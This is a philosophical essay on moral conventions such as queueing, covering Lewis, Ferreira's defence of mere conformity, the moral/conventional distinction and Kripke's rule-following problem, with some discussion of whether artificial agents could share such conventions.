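# Can machines share context-dependent moral conventions without understanding them?

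## What a moral convention is and how it depends on circumstances

A moral convention is a shared way of acting that could have been different but that people have a moral duty to follow wherever it is in force. Queueing is an example. In most shops, customers form a line, the cashier serves whoever is at the front, and someone who skips the line does the others a small wrong. At a crowded bar, other patrons go straight to the counter and try to catch the barkeeper's eye, and those who already have drinks stay put, so a lone queuer may never reach the front. The philosopher Marinus Ferreira uses this contrast in *Limited Conventions about Morals* (2017) to show that what a person should do can depend on what everyone nearby is going to do.

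Philosophers have studied conventions mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Psychologists have studied them by asking children which rules a teacher could abolish. Artificial agents that deal with people now encounter the same rules, which raises the question of whether such an agent can take part in a convention or only copy it.

### The queue as a game

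Suppose you and another customer reach a counter at the same time, and each of you must either queue or press forward. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other customer's. The numbers are invented.

| | The other queues | The other presses forward |
|---|---|---|
| **You queue** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **You press forward** | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are coordination equilibria, meaning that nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves or another, acted differently. Each customer gets 3 when both queue or both press forward. If either customer alone switches, both are worse off, because the one pressing forward gets 1 and the one queueing gets 0.

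A coordination equilibrium is a stronger condition than the better-known Nash equilibrium, which only requires that nobody could do better by changing their *own* action. *Conventions and Moral Norms* (Verbeek, 2008) illustrates the difference with two farmers who can each choose whether to help the other with the harvest. They get 2 each if both help and 1 each if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to help, because a farmer who alone began to help would fall from 1 to 0. But it is not a coordination equilibrium, because each farmer would rise from 1 to 3 if the *other* one began to help.

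In the counter example, let *q* be the chance that the other customer queues. Queueing is worth 3*q* on average, and pressing forward is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, so queueing is better only if *q* is above 3/5. A customer with no idea what the other will do (*q* = 1/2) expects 1.5 from queueing and 2 from pressing forward, so they press forward. In this model, customers have the same wishes in the shop and at the bar. Only *q* differs, and a customer can't work it out from the wish to get served.

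### Lewis's definition

The standard account of how people come to have such expectations without ever making an agreement is that of the American philosopher David Lewis. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), starts from a list of everyday coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on or who should ring back when a telephone call drops, and argues that a convention is a settled solution to a problem of this kind that keeps coming up. His final definition has five clauses. Put in terms of a town's shoppers, queueing is a convention among them if, in almost any case where several of them wait for one server:

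1. almost all of them queue;
2. almost all of them expect almost all the others to queue;
3. almost all of them have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. almost all of them want any further person to queue as well, given that nearly everyone does;
5. there is an incompatible alternative, such as pressing forward, that almost all of them would want any further person to follow if nearly everyone were following *that*.

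All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each shopper knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that everyone knows it, and so on.

The fourth clause is the coordination equilibrium again, and the fifth makes the arrangement arbitrary, meaning that another would have worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts how critics have attacked nearly every part. Margaret Gilbert objected that a circle of friends can have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner even though hardly anyone still sends them, which violates the first clause. Tyler Burge objected to the requirement that people know of an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional because they could have learned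 another with about as much effort. If he is right, people can keep up a convention while badly misunderstanding what it is.

Lewis defines a convention mostly by people's mental states. A shopper who stands in line purely from habit helps satisfy the first clause, which requires people to conform, but not the second, which requires them to expect others to conform. Verbeek goes further and defines a convention by the expectations alone, since a norm can persist even when people often disobey it.

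### How a convention can bind morally

None of the five clauses mentions duty, but Lewis thought that duty would tend to follow anyway. Once the queue is established, you know that the others expect and want you to join it, and you want to as well, given what they are doing. Other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and other people's. If you don't join, the others will also think badly of you. Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency. Rational agents could satisfy every clause without ever thinking that anyone *ought* to keep to the arrangement. Even when people do think they ought to conform, the "ought" need not be moral, since a breach of fashion or etiquette is often not wrong at all.

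Another difficulty is that the two customers in the game want the same thing, whereas moral rules are most useful where people want different things, as in a real queue, where the person at the back would rather be at the front. Verbeek therefore drops the third clause and lets people meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each harvest there is a chance *p* that the two farmers will face each other again. One of them plays tit-for-tat, which means helping the first time and afterwards doing whatever the other did last. Against such a neighbour, tit-for-tat earns 2/(1 − *p*) on average and never helping earns 2 + 1/(1 − *p*), so tit-for-tat does better when *p* is above one half. (Verbeek gives the threshold as one third, but his own formulas yield one half.) The strategy can be refined to allow for mistakes, so that a farmer who has wrongly refused help regains good standing by helping once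 unconditionally. The result looks much like an ordinary moral rule of mutual aid. But a community in which nobody ever helps is just as stable in this model, so the model shows that a decent convention can exist under conflict but doesn't explain why a breach of it would *wrong* anyone. Verbeek explains this by appealing to virtues such as fairness and trustworthiness, which are dispositions not to let down people who are counting on you.

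Some philosophers hold what Laura Valentini calls the deflationary view, that you ought to follow a social norm only because of the independent merits of what it prescribes, such as safety or fairness. Valentini disagrees in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*. She imagines a family who borrow a grill from the next tent while its owners are away and put everything back, so the owners return without noticing. Nobody is worse off, and a property norm that allowed harmless borrowing would have been just as acceptable, so it is hard to find anything wrong with the borrowing except that it broke the norm people there actually have. Valentini concludes that the duty to follow the norm comes from respect for other people's commitments, provided that those commitments are morally permissible. In *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* she adds that the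 commitments must be authentic and that following the norm must not be too burdensome.

A deflationist can deny that the family did anything wrong, and Nieswandt, in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that there is any such basic duty to honour what others are committed to. Both sides will usually agree that you shouldn't push into a queue, but they disagree about why. They therefore also disagree about whether someone who understands the queue must understand that it is fair or that the people in it have committed themselves to it.

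### Moral rules, conventional rules, and duties that are both

Many psychologists would object to the phrase "moral convention", because an influential line of research, begun by Elliot Turiel in the 1970s, treats morality and convention as separate things. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier held that young children see all rules alike, as commands that adults enforce. Turiel told children short stories about misdeeds and asked whether each act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in another school or at another time, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the results as overwhelmingly in his favour. By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children judged hitting wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, and gave the harm as their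 reason. They judged chewing gum in class wrong only where a rule forbade it, and their reasons were the rule, the threat of punishment or the need for order.

It is less clear whether adults, or people in all cultures, draw the same line. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar regarded it as a moral offence for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people saw the act as harmful, because they believed it would deny the father's soul salvation. Jonathan Haidt then asked people about acts he had designed to be harmless, such as a family eating its own dog after a car had killed it. More people treated these acts as moral offences in Recife, in the poorer north of Brazil, than in Philadelphia, and social class made a larger difference than the city did.

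Kelly and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, affect, and the moral/conventional distinction*, pointed out that almost all the evidence came from schoolyard-type misdeeds. When they asked about adult cases such as whipping, the pattern largely disappeared. *Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* offers a defence of Turiel, though the dispute is still open. In several of those cases the victims had broken a rule, so the harm looked like punishment, and people may well think that punishment depends on authority in a way that hitting an innocent child does not.

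Pushing into a queue is hard to classify as either a moral or a conventional violation. By Turiel's questions, the rule against it has the marks of a convention, because a shopkeeper could abolish the queue by handing out numbered tickets and because, as Valentini notes, people are expected to queue for the bus in Britain but not in Italy. Yet the people who were waiting will complain that pushing in is unfair, which is a moral complaint.

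*All Together Now*, an article defending conventionalism about everyday duties, uses "conventional norm" to mean a standard that people in a practice expect each other to meet. Some conventional norms, such as a custom of binding daughters' feet, have no moral force and are *merely* conventional. Others are conventionally mediated moral duties, such as the duties to drive on the right and to pay taxes. These duties are truly binding, and a convention helps make them binding and determine exactly what they require. The duty not to murder is not conventionally mediated, because no convention plays any part in justifying it.

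The article argues by analogy with law that moral conventions bind. People need some web of social institutions to have important human goods, and institutions come with norms. Each norm in the web therefore binds by default, without separate proof, unless it typically violates weightier moral considerations, as foot-binding plainly does. Ferreira addresses the same topic with what he calls limited conventions, which settle what moral principles leave open.

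### Scope, exception and extension

A duty of this kind depends on circumstances in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

The *scope* of a convention is where it is in force. The queueing convention applies at the baker's but not at the bar, so a man who goes straight to the counter at the bar breaks no rule. This is different from breaking the rule at the baker's for a good reason.

An *exception* is a case where the convention is still in force but something more important outweighs it. When a woman whose child is choking runs to the front of the queue at a pharmacy, the others still have a claim to their turn, but the child's need outweighs it. Philosophers call such a duty *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it without cancelling it. *All Together Now* traces this feature to a limit on what conventions can take into account. People keep to a convention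 partly because they see others keeping to it, so its conditions have to be ones that ordinary participants can check. A queue can allow for a visible emergency, but not easily for a man in severe pain who shows no sign of it, although morally he may have just as good a reason to go first.

An exception is also different from a lapse. Valentini imagines villagers so shaken by news of a violent attack that they forget to queue for the bus and to criticise each other for not queuing. They would apologise if someone pointed this out, so the norm still existed.

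*Extension* is how the convention applies to a new kind of case. For example, a bakery that has always had a queue might start taking orders by telephone. The practice doesn't yet settle whether a customer who rang at noon comes before one who walked in at five past, because nobody has met the case often enough for a regular response to form. *All Together Now* treats this as a general limit on conventions, which can be extremely intricate, as tea ceremonies are, but cannot provide for very unusual cases.

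### Sharing a convention and grasping its justification

People can share a convention to different degrees. At the lowest degree, they simply act alike. In Valentini's example, many Italians eat pasta at lunch or dinner, and no one criticises those who don't. At the next degree, people expect each other to act that way. Joining the back of a line makes sense only if you expect others to do the same. At the highest degree, people hold each other to account. They object when someone pushes in, and accept the objection when they do it themselves. Each degree usually builds on the one before, but not always. In Gilbert's example, friends may go on reproaching each other for not writing thank-you notes even though almost none of them writes any.

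None of this requires anyone to know what the convention is for. A person knows what a queue requires if they know to go to the back and wait their turn. To grasp its justification, they must know why that rule holds: everyone here wants to be served without a scuffle, several arrangements would have worked, people expect this one, and those already waiting have relied on it. Ferreira distinguishes mere conformity, which is doing what a convention requires without accurately understanding why, from knowing conformity, where the person can also give the reasoning. Acting *because* it is the rule, which Verbeek calls complying, lies somewhere between the two. A child can comply by queuing because it is the rule, without knowing why the rule exists.

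A whole community can be in a similar position to the child. *All Together Now* retells the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard's account of the Azande of central Africa, who identified witches by giving poison to an animal and asking about each suspect in turn. If the animal died, the suspect was judged to be the witch and had to make amends. There were no witches, so the participants' explanation of the practice was false. Even so, everyone knew from the result what to do next, and the practice settled quarrels that might have turned violent.

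The question is whether an artificial agent that follows a context-dependent moral convention without grasping why it holds can share it with the people who live by it. One view is that conforming is enough, provided the agent reliably does what the convention requires in the circumstances where it applies. Another is that following a rule depends on training and on a practice shared with others who can correct you, so whether the agent shares the convention depends on whether it has a place in that practice. A third is that no finite set of rules gives the right answer in every case, so an agent equipped only with rules will eventually go wrong when circumstances change. The most demanding view is that sharing a convention means responding to the reasons that justify it, which takes more than accurate conformity.

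## The view that conforming is enough

Ferreira argues that people can take part in their community's moral life by following its conventions, even if they don't know the principles behind those conventions or have them badly wrong. He claims that in many situations people can do what their principles require only by following a convention, and that following a convention takes very little understanding. If both claims are true, an agent can do the right thing in those situations without understanding why it is right.

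### Where principles leave the choice open

Ferreira does not think morality as a whole is a product of convention. He takes people's moral principles as given and looks at cases where those principles leave several options open. Sometimes the options are clear and equally good, like driving on the left or the right. Sometimes the principles are vague. For example, most people agree that a person becomes an adult in their late teens or early twenties, but countries set the age of majority anywhere from 15 to 21.

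An open choice is harmless if you are acting alone, but it causes trouble when your best option depends on what other people pick. Suppose all the guests at a wedding feel they ought to help furnish the couple's new home. If five guests each bring a bread-maker, the couple has four too many. You can often predict what decent people will do from what their principles require, but here the principles don't require any particular gift. You can't predict what the others will buy, so you don't know what you should buy either, and being more conscientious doesn't help. Ferreira calls this the strategic underdetermination problem. A gift registry solves it. Once another guest has marked off the bread-maker, it would be wrong for you to buy one, although nothing in the duty to be generous concerns bread-makers.

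In a shop, likewise, a principle of fairness might rule out serving men before women, but it doesn't determine whether customers should line up or take numbered tickets. *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* (2016) considers a similar possibility, that social practices could give moral direction where reasons independent of any practice don't provide enough.

Ferreira's claim is conditional, because a set of principles that settled every case would need no convention to supplement it. He doesn't try to prove that no such set exists, but he argues that the main moral theories all leave some cases unsettled. Even people who agree that the right act is the one with the best consequences can only estimate those consequences. If their estimates have a margin of error, each of them will see several acts that might be best, and none can be sure which one the others will choose.

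### Why every settled solution is a convention

Ferreira keeps the structure of the queueing game, with its two coordination equilibria, but the payoffs now measure how well an outcome fits the principles people share instead of how much each customer likes it. He calls an outcome *benign* if no single person, by acting differently, could have brought about one that fits those principles better. A limited convention picks one of the several benign outcomes that the principles allow.

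A community has a *settled response* to such a problem when almost everyone acts in a way that leads to the same benign outcome, does so reliably and without prompting, and expects the others to do so too. Ferreira argues that any settled response meets all five clauses of Lewis's definition of a convention:

1. Almost everyone conforms and expects the others to conform, because that is what "settled" means. This gives Lewis's first two clauses.
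2. Everyone is trying to follow the same principles, so they rank the possible outcomes in roughly the same way. This gives the third.
3. The principles can't lead everyone to the same option, so something else must do it, such as an agreement, a precedent or an accident that people went on to copy.
4. Whatever it is, once people rely on it they come to expect each other to act on it.
5. Those expectations are general, so people also expect each other to have them, and so on. This is what Lewis calls common knowledge, although it only takes shared belief.
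6. Almost everyone therefore prefers that people keep to the arrangement in force, and would have preferred the alternative if *that* had been in force. This gives the last two clauses.

The argument depends heavily on its definition of a settled response, and the fifth step needs more explanation. Shoppers could all queue, and all expect the others to queue, without having any view about what the others expect of them. Ferreira answers that people don't need to have these further expectations in mind, as long as they can produce them when asked, just as speakers can build a sentence with many nested clauses but rarely do. The sixth step also relies on the second, because expecting people to queue is not the same as wanting them to. Shoppers want others to queue because, by the principles they share, not queuing would make things worse.

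Ferreira thinks a limited convention binds people morally because the principle behind it does. Where the principle alone leaves the choice open, following the convention is the only reliable way to follow the principle. Someone who ignores the convention also frustrates people who were depending on them, for no good reason. Because the duty comes from the principle, the view doesn't turn every habit into a duty. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by it, but he had no duty to keep walking, because no principle required him to help them tell the time.

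### The baker, the child and the Samaritan

Suppose someone asks you to close a door. You need to know which door they mean, how it swings and when the latch has caught. Ferreira calls this *first-order* knowledge. *Higher-order* knowledge is about the request itself, such as why the person made it. If you don't know that they wanted to stop a draught, you can still close the door properly, but you might then open a window and let in the breeze.

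Bakers are often in this position. A baker knows how to knead dough, and may know that badly kneaded bread collapses in the oven. The baker needn't know that kneading forms strands of gluten, which trap bubbles of carbon dioxide. People baked good bread for thousands of years before anybody knew this.

Mere conformity and knowing conformity are the two ends of a scale, and most people are somewhere in between. The knowing end is the Stoic sage, who understands everything that makes an act right and acts on that understanding. Ferreira puts a moral version of Blockhead at the other end. Blockhead is the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which behaves like a normal person only because its instructions cover every detail.

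A person can succeed even with wildly false beliefs. Ferreira imagines a Silly Samaritan who finds an injured man by the road, takes him to safety and pays for his care, all because he thinks the man is a leprechaun who will reward him with a pot of gold. The Samaritan is even wrong about how leprechauns behave in stories. The injured man recovers, but this is luck, and nobody could count on the Samaritan to help the next injured man.

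Ferreira uses the example of a hot stove to explain how ignorant people can succeed *reliably*. A child who understands that the stove will burn them avoids getting burnt, and so does a child who only knows that their parents have told them not to touch it. Ferreira calls understanding the heat the *privileged method*, because it captures the reason for staying away. Obeying the parents is an *alternative method* that has nothing to do with heat but leads to the same result as long as the parents forbid what is in fact dangerous.

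The obedient child is reliable because the parents are. If the family buys a heater and the parents forget to mention it, the child who understands how burns happen will probably keep away, but the obedient child may not. A newcomer to a shop can rely on the other customers in the same way, by copying them, and will then get the queue right wherever they do.

### Conventions without insight

Ferreira thinks conventions are like a parent's order, which a child can obey whatever the parents' reasons for giving it. A queue works only if people expect each other to queue, but how they came to expect it makes no difference. Lewis wanted conventions to work this way because he was trying to explain how a language could be conventional when its first speakers had no language in which to agree on it.

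Ferreira thinks Lewis should have gone further. Lewis still required people to know that another arrangement was possible, and Burge's isolated society, which took its own language for the only possible one, suggests that this is too strict. On Lewis's reading, each shopper must have a conditional preference that, if the others queue, any remaining person queues too. On Ferreira's weaker reading, it is enough that queueing is in fact the practice and that the shoppers want people to queue. A man who has never imagined any other way to run a shop can meet this condition. He knows what to do and what the others will do, but not that queueing is one of several possible equilibria.

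Some philosophers have gone much further. Brian Skyrms, who uses evolutionary game theory, has shown that even creatures that plausibly have no mental states, such as insects and bacteria, can take part in an evolutionary counterpart of Lewis's conventions. Ruth Millikan, who draws on biology, describes how male hoverflies fly to intercept dark dots that zigzag across their field of vision. Only a small minority of these chases end with a female, but that is enough for both the species and the behaviour to survive.

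These cases show that a useful pattern can persist even if no participant understands it, but they don't show that hoverflies share a convention. Ferreira himself points out that the flies' behaviour isn't a convention in Millikan's sense, because they don't pick it up from each other. A hoverfly that chases the wrong dot also does no moral wrong to the others.

### What mere conformity costs

Ferreira concedes that mere conformity is second-best. A mere conformer knows what to do in the situations the convention covers, but the convention gives them no guidance in new ones and little basis for judging whether it is good.

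He illustrates the difficulty with a new situation in which there are four options, A, B, C and D. The principles exclude C and D, but each person still has to choose between A and B without knowing which the others will pick. He uses only letters, but we can imagine customers in a new shop, where A is forming a line, B is taking numbered tickets, C is serving men first and D is serving whoever tips the cashier most. One customer, X, doesn't know that the principles exclude C. X may therefore choose C, so the others have to allow for that too. If they aren't sure whether X knows, they don't even know which options they have to allow for. Another customer, Y, might know that C is excluded but not that D is, and then the others would have to allow for all four options.

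False beliefs do more damage than gaps in knowledge. Suppose Z wrongly believes that the principles exclude A and D. Z then chooses between B and C, having kept a bad option and ruled out a good one. Ferreira gives no probabilities, but we can easily add them by assuming that each person picks at random from the options they think are open.

| Person | Options they think are open | Chance of picking a permitted option | Chance of matching someone who knows the principles |
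|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the principles | A, B | 1 | 1/2 |
| X, ignorant about C | A, B, C | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Y, ignorant about D | A, B, D | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Z, mistaken about A and D | B, C | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A convention would remove the problem because everyone would expect the same choice, such as A. The errors matter when no convention exists yet or when the old one has stopped working.

False beliefs also lead to what Ferreira calls *faulty extrapolation*, drawing wrong conclusions about new cases from a mistaken idea of why a rule holds. Parents tell children to respect their elders. Ferreira supposes that this is good advice because older people know the established practices, which are mostly good. Many young people conclude instead that whatever an elder tells them to do is right *because* an elder said it. Some obey without question, which goes wrong when the practices need to change.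 Others decide that "right" only means "good for the elders" and reject practices that would have helped them and everyone else.

Similarly, a boy who thinks people line up to please the shopkeeper will queue perfectly every day, but he may also think it fine for the shopkeeper's friends to go straight to the front. Someone who had no idea why people queue wouldn't draw that conclusion, though they couldn't say what was wrong with it either.

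### Why Ferreira defends it anyway

Ferreira replies that mere conformity doesn't cause the ignorance. People are already ignorant, and a convention lets them do some things right anyway, much as glasses help people with poor sight. In a community with a given amount of moral knowledge, conventions that people can follow blindly let them do some good in addition to what they can each work out for themselves. He concludes that insisting on your own understanding means choosing "failure over success".

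An obvious objection is that people can also conform blindly to a bad practice, and do more harm together than they would separately. Ferreira answers that people with no reliable way of doing right are adrift in any case, and that there is no general way to compare one kind of moral failure with another. This isn't convincing. Foot-binding did its harm *because* so many families coordinated on it, and a community with no settled custom might well have done less harm. Ferreira shows that blind conformity to a good convention is better than no conformity, but not that a community is always better off with blind conformers.

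His other defence appeals to moral education. Young children can learn to recognise a situation and do what people do in it long before they can understand the principles, and taking part helps them learn the reasons. A group can also rely on one member's understanding, since they all benefit if that member knows what to do and the others follow. If only people with full understanding could take part, many would fail to conform, and even those who understood would lose the benefit, because a convention such as queuing works only if enough people follow it.

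### Taking part without knowing it

Many philosophers hold that acting together requires a special attitude, such as Margaret Gilbert's joint commitment or Michael Bratman's shared intentions. Ferreira disagrees, and extends one of Lewis's examples to explain why. Four campers agree to look for firewood in four different directions to cover the most ground. One leaves, and a newcomer who knows nothing of the agreement sees the others set off north, east and south, and goes west. In time newcomers could replace all the original campers. Ferreira adds a version in which nobody made an agreement. One camper happened to go north, another went the opposite way, and the rest took the directions that were left. Each may have had a different reason, including wanting to get away from the others, but the pattern of behaviour is the same in every version.

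Ferreira describes an extreme case, which he calls *rational alienation*, in which someone reliably plays a part in a social practice without knowing it. His example is the man in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, whom Ferreira calls Ted. Ted receives cards covered in symbols, looks them up in a manual and passes other cards out. The symbols are Chinese and his replies make sense, but he doesn't know that he is communicating with anybody. If a card warns that the building is on fire, he may send out a sensible answer and stay where he is. Searle used the case to argue that following a program in this way isn't understanding. Ferreira accepts that Ted doesn't understand, but points out that he is still taking part in a conversation. He thinks soldiers, officials and schoolchildren are often in a milder version of this position, though he offers this as a familiar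 possibility, not a finding.

Ferreira gives several reasons why people might keep up a practice whose point they can't see. They may have no cause to question what everyone takes for granted, see that others depend on them, assume that somebody else knows the reason, or have made one up. He even thinks that a practice could exist whose point nobody has ever known. It is harder to see how such a practice could be a *limited convention*, because his own argument derives Lewis's third clause from people conscientiously following the same principles. Lewis requires the clause to hold only for almost everyone, so it leaves room for a few people like Ted, but not obviously for a whole community of them.

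Bratman and Gilbert could also grant that the newcomer collects firewood efficiently but deny that the campers are collecting it *together*. The camp gets its wood either way, so the remaining dispute is over whether fitting into a pattern amounts to sharing it.

### Can a moral duty depend on a practice?

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood reject Ferreira's starting point. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), as Ferreira reports it, they argue that moral norms never depend on what people in a community happen to do. Murder, for instance, isn't wrong just because people here refrain from it. They class any norm that depends even partly on a practice as a social norm. They accept that practices can fill in details. For example, if you have a moral duty to obey the law, you have to find out what the law is. But they say the practice plays only a secondary part, and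 the moral principle justifies the duty.

Ferreira replies that the murder example shows only that a practice can't be the *whole* basis of a moral norm. One act can serve several purposes. A guest who brings wine to dinner follows a custom, adds to a pleasant evening, thanks the host and honours a principle of hospitality. In that community, following the custom is how people honour the principle, so the two don't compete. He also thinks the comparison with the law fails, because a duty to obey the law is already definite and you only have to look up the details, whereas in the cases he is interested in, the principle doesn't require anything definite until a practice exists.

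He then uses their own theory against them. They say norms exist so that people can hold each other to account, but people need conventions to do that too. Suppose friends at a bar take turns buying rounds, and one of them, Ali, politely buys only his own drinks. Hospitality doesn't settle whether this is a breach or a harmless quirk. Bob is wrong to complain if the group treats it as a quirk, and Carlos is wrong to let it pass if the group treats it as a breach. So the ability to hold people to account includes knowing what their group treats as a breach.

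Brennan and his colleagues could still say that we have a basic duty, independent of any practice, not to frustrate people who are relying on us, and that the queue only determines what this duty requires today. Ferreira's own explanation of why conventions bind comes close to this. Which account is right makes little difference for a mere conformer, since on either one joining the queue is how you do right by the people in it.

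### From people to machines

Ferreira's thesis is about people, and he uses Blockhead and the Chinese Room only to show how little understanding a participant might need. Extending the thesis to artificial agents is an inference that needs several further assumptions. The inference is that if a convention requires only that its participants recognise the situation and respond reliably, it shouldn't matter whether a participant is a child or a machine.

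One assumption behind this view is that the agent can tell where the convention is in force. A robot that fetches people's shopping, for example, has to queue at the baker's but go straight to the counter at the bar. Ferreira can take this ability for granted because he is writing about people who grow up among the practices they follow, but someone would have to show that a machine has it.

The agent must also be the kind of thing that can be a party to a convention. Ferreira compares setting your clock by the sun, by Kant's walk and by the bell in the town's clock tower. The sun can't be a party to a convention because it can't adjust to what people expect. Kant could have adjusted, but his neighbours only predicted his walk and had no claim to it. The bell-ringer should ring at noon, and the townspeople can complain if he doesn't. Ferreira holds that conventions involve only regularities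 like the bell-ringer's. A robot that changes its behaviour when the local custom changes is unlike the sun. It is less clear whether a customer it pushes past has a complaint against the robot itself, or only against whoever built or sent it.

It is also unclear how much the agent must know about other people. In his chapter on mere conformity, Ferreira says that each participant must correctly grasp that the others have the relevant expectations. In the chapter on rational alienation, he says that participants need only know what to do in a type of situation. A robot programmed to stand behind the last person in line could meet the second, weaker requirement, but to meet the first it would need some model of what the people in the line expect.

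Ferreira's defence of mere conformity doesn't automatically carry over from children to robots. A child will live in the community anyway, and will do worse if not allowed to conform blindly. A robot's owner could do the shopping instead, so the robot has to be compared with a person who may understand the queue. People's misunderstandings also vary, so others can often correct them, whereas a thousand copies of the same robot might all share Z's mistake.

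## The view that rule-following rests on training and shared practice

A mere conformer, in Ferreira's sense, knows what to do in a queue but not why people queue. Ludwig Wittgenstein found a problem even in knowing what to do. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another when everything the person has done so far fits both. One answer is that there is a right and a wrong way to go on only within a practice in which people teach and correct each other. If so, an agent could behave perfectly for years and still not be following our rule.

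### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out series of numbers. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the teacher checks his work up to 1000. When asked to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but he says that he went on in the same way. Showing him the old examples again doesn't help, because they fit what he is doing now. He naturally takes the order as other people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking in the direction from fingertip to wrist.

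The teacher can reply that she *meant* him to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein doesn't deny this, but he asks what it amounts to. She probably wasn't thinking of that step when she gave the order, and she can't have been thinking of every step, because the steps never end. She might say she meant him to skip one number and write the next, every time. The pupil can accept that sentence too and still disagree with her about what it requires after 1000.

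She also can't end the disagreement by giving him a rule for reading the rule. You could follow a signpost in the direction it points or in the opposite direction, and you could misread a second sign that explained the first. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, nobody could understand any rule, because each interpretation would be another rule that needs interpreting.

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus", which works like this:

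- if both numbers are below 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, the answer to 68 + 57 that is faithful to your past use is 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 *plus* 57 is 125 and asks only what makes it true that you meant plus. You could say you learnt to count out two heaps and then count them together, but the sceptic can ask the same question about "count". Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, notes that the choice of 57 is arbitrary, and that Kripke's readers can find the question compelling even though they have all added numbers larger than 57.

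### The same doubt about "wait your turn"

Suppose a girl has learnt to wait her turn at a bakery that has never had twenty customers at once, and where nobody has ever left the line and come back. At least three rules fit everything she has seen and done.

| Rule | Six people waiting | A woman ahead of her steps out to fetch her purse and returns | Twenty-five people waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let everyone who joined before you go first | Wait | Let the woman back in | Wait |
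| Let everyone standing ahead of you go first | Wait | The woman goes to the back | Wait |
| Let those who joined before you go first if fewer than twenty are waiting; otherwise go to the front | Wait | Let the woman back in | Go to the front |

Customers do argue about the woman with the purse. Nobody would propose the twenty-person rule, but nothing in the girl's experience excludes it. Her parents could explain that her turn comes when the baker has served everyone who joined before her, but she would then need to know what counts as joining. For example, a man might put his basket down at the end of the line and go to look at the cakes, and she would have to decide whether he had joined. Her parents could add a rule about baskets, but she would need to know how to apply that rule too.

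Lewis noticed that conventions face the same difficulty. In *Pre-conventions*, Celano (2016) quotes his remark that precedents would be "completely ambiguous and worthless" if people didn't happen to notice the same analogies. Lewis's five clauses therefore assume that "queueing" picks out one way of acting, which it does only because people find the same cases similar. Celano adds that some of these shared tendencies probably belong to humans in general and others only to a particular group. The girl ignores the twenty-person rule because no ordinary child would see it as a way of doing the same thing. A machine that learnt from the same examples might not share that tendency.

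### Looking for the rule in the person who follows it

The ordinary rule and the twenty-person rule require the same actions for the first nineteen customers. Saying that the girl has grasped the rule, and that her grasp carries her on like a train on rails, doesn't explain what makes it true that she is following one rule rather than the other. Lane calls this the rules-as-rails picture and grants that it captures how following a rule feels.

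A less mysterious proposal is that her dispositions determine which rule she follows. She follows the ordinary rule because she would wait behind twenty-five people. Similarly, you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked.

Kripke's main objection to explaining rules by dispositions is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A man might look for the end of the line at eye level and so reliably overlook anyone in a wheelchair. If his dispositions fixed his rule, his rule would be to wait behind everyone who is standing, and he would be following it perfectly. A woman in a wheelchair whom he cut in front of couldn't say that he had got "wait your turn" wrong. Counting only what he would do in good conditions, when he is paying proper attention, doesn't repair the proposal. We would have to define those conditions as the ones in which he notices everyone whose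 turn comes before his, and this relies on the rule we were trying to explain.

Knowing someone's dispositions also lets us predict what they will do, but not what a rule requires of them. Lane's example is the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a patient's body going after the brain had stopped working. Doctors had a duty to care for the living, but they couldn't tell whether such a patient was alive or whether switching off the machine was killing. A psychologist might have predicted their decision, but that wouldn't have shown it was right.

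### Agreement in the community

Kripke's own solution, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is to consider the person as a member of a community. We say that a child can add when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. In the same way, the man who overlooks the wheelchair is wrong because the other customers would tell him so. Lane defends a version of this called the language-game picture. On this view, whether someone is going on in the same way depends on standards that the community tacitly agrees on, and no deeper fact explains the agreement. The agreement could break down at any time, as it did with the ventilator, until doctors and others came to recognise brain death as the death of the person.

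Simon Blackburn objected that this only moves the difficulty from the individual to the group. If whatever seems right to me is right, I can't be wrong, and a community can't be wrong either if whatever seems right to it is right. Lane replies that people justify what they do by answering each other's demands for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask whether a whole community is justified apart from any such exchange. He compares that question to asking whether it is five o'clock on the sun.

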